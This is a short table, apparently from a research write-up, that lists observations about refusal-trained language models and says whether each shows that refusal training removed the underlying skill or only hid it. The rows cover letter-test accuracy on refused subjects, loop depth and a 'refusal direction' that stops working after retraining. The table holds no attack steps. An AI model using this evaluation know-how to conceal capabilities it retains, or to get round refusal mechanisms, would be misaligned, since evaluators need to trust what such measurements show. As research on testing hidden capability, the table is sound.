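| Letter-test accuracy falls below the earlier model's on refused subjects only | Coupling, for recall | Needs the same amount of harmless training as a control |
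| One model does equally well with letters on questions it refuses and questions it answers | Neither on its own | A loss common to all the questions would look the same |
| Fewer loops reduce refusal more than skill | Neither | Shows that the two can separate, not what training changed |
| Refusal training lowers scores at few loops but not at full depth | Coupling, weakly | Refusals could explain the drop |
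| The old refusal direction stops working after retraining | Neither | The direction may have moved |
| Scores match on easy tests, or on harmful tasks that need only harmless skills | Neither | The test couldn't have shown a loss |
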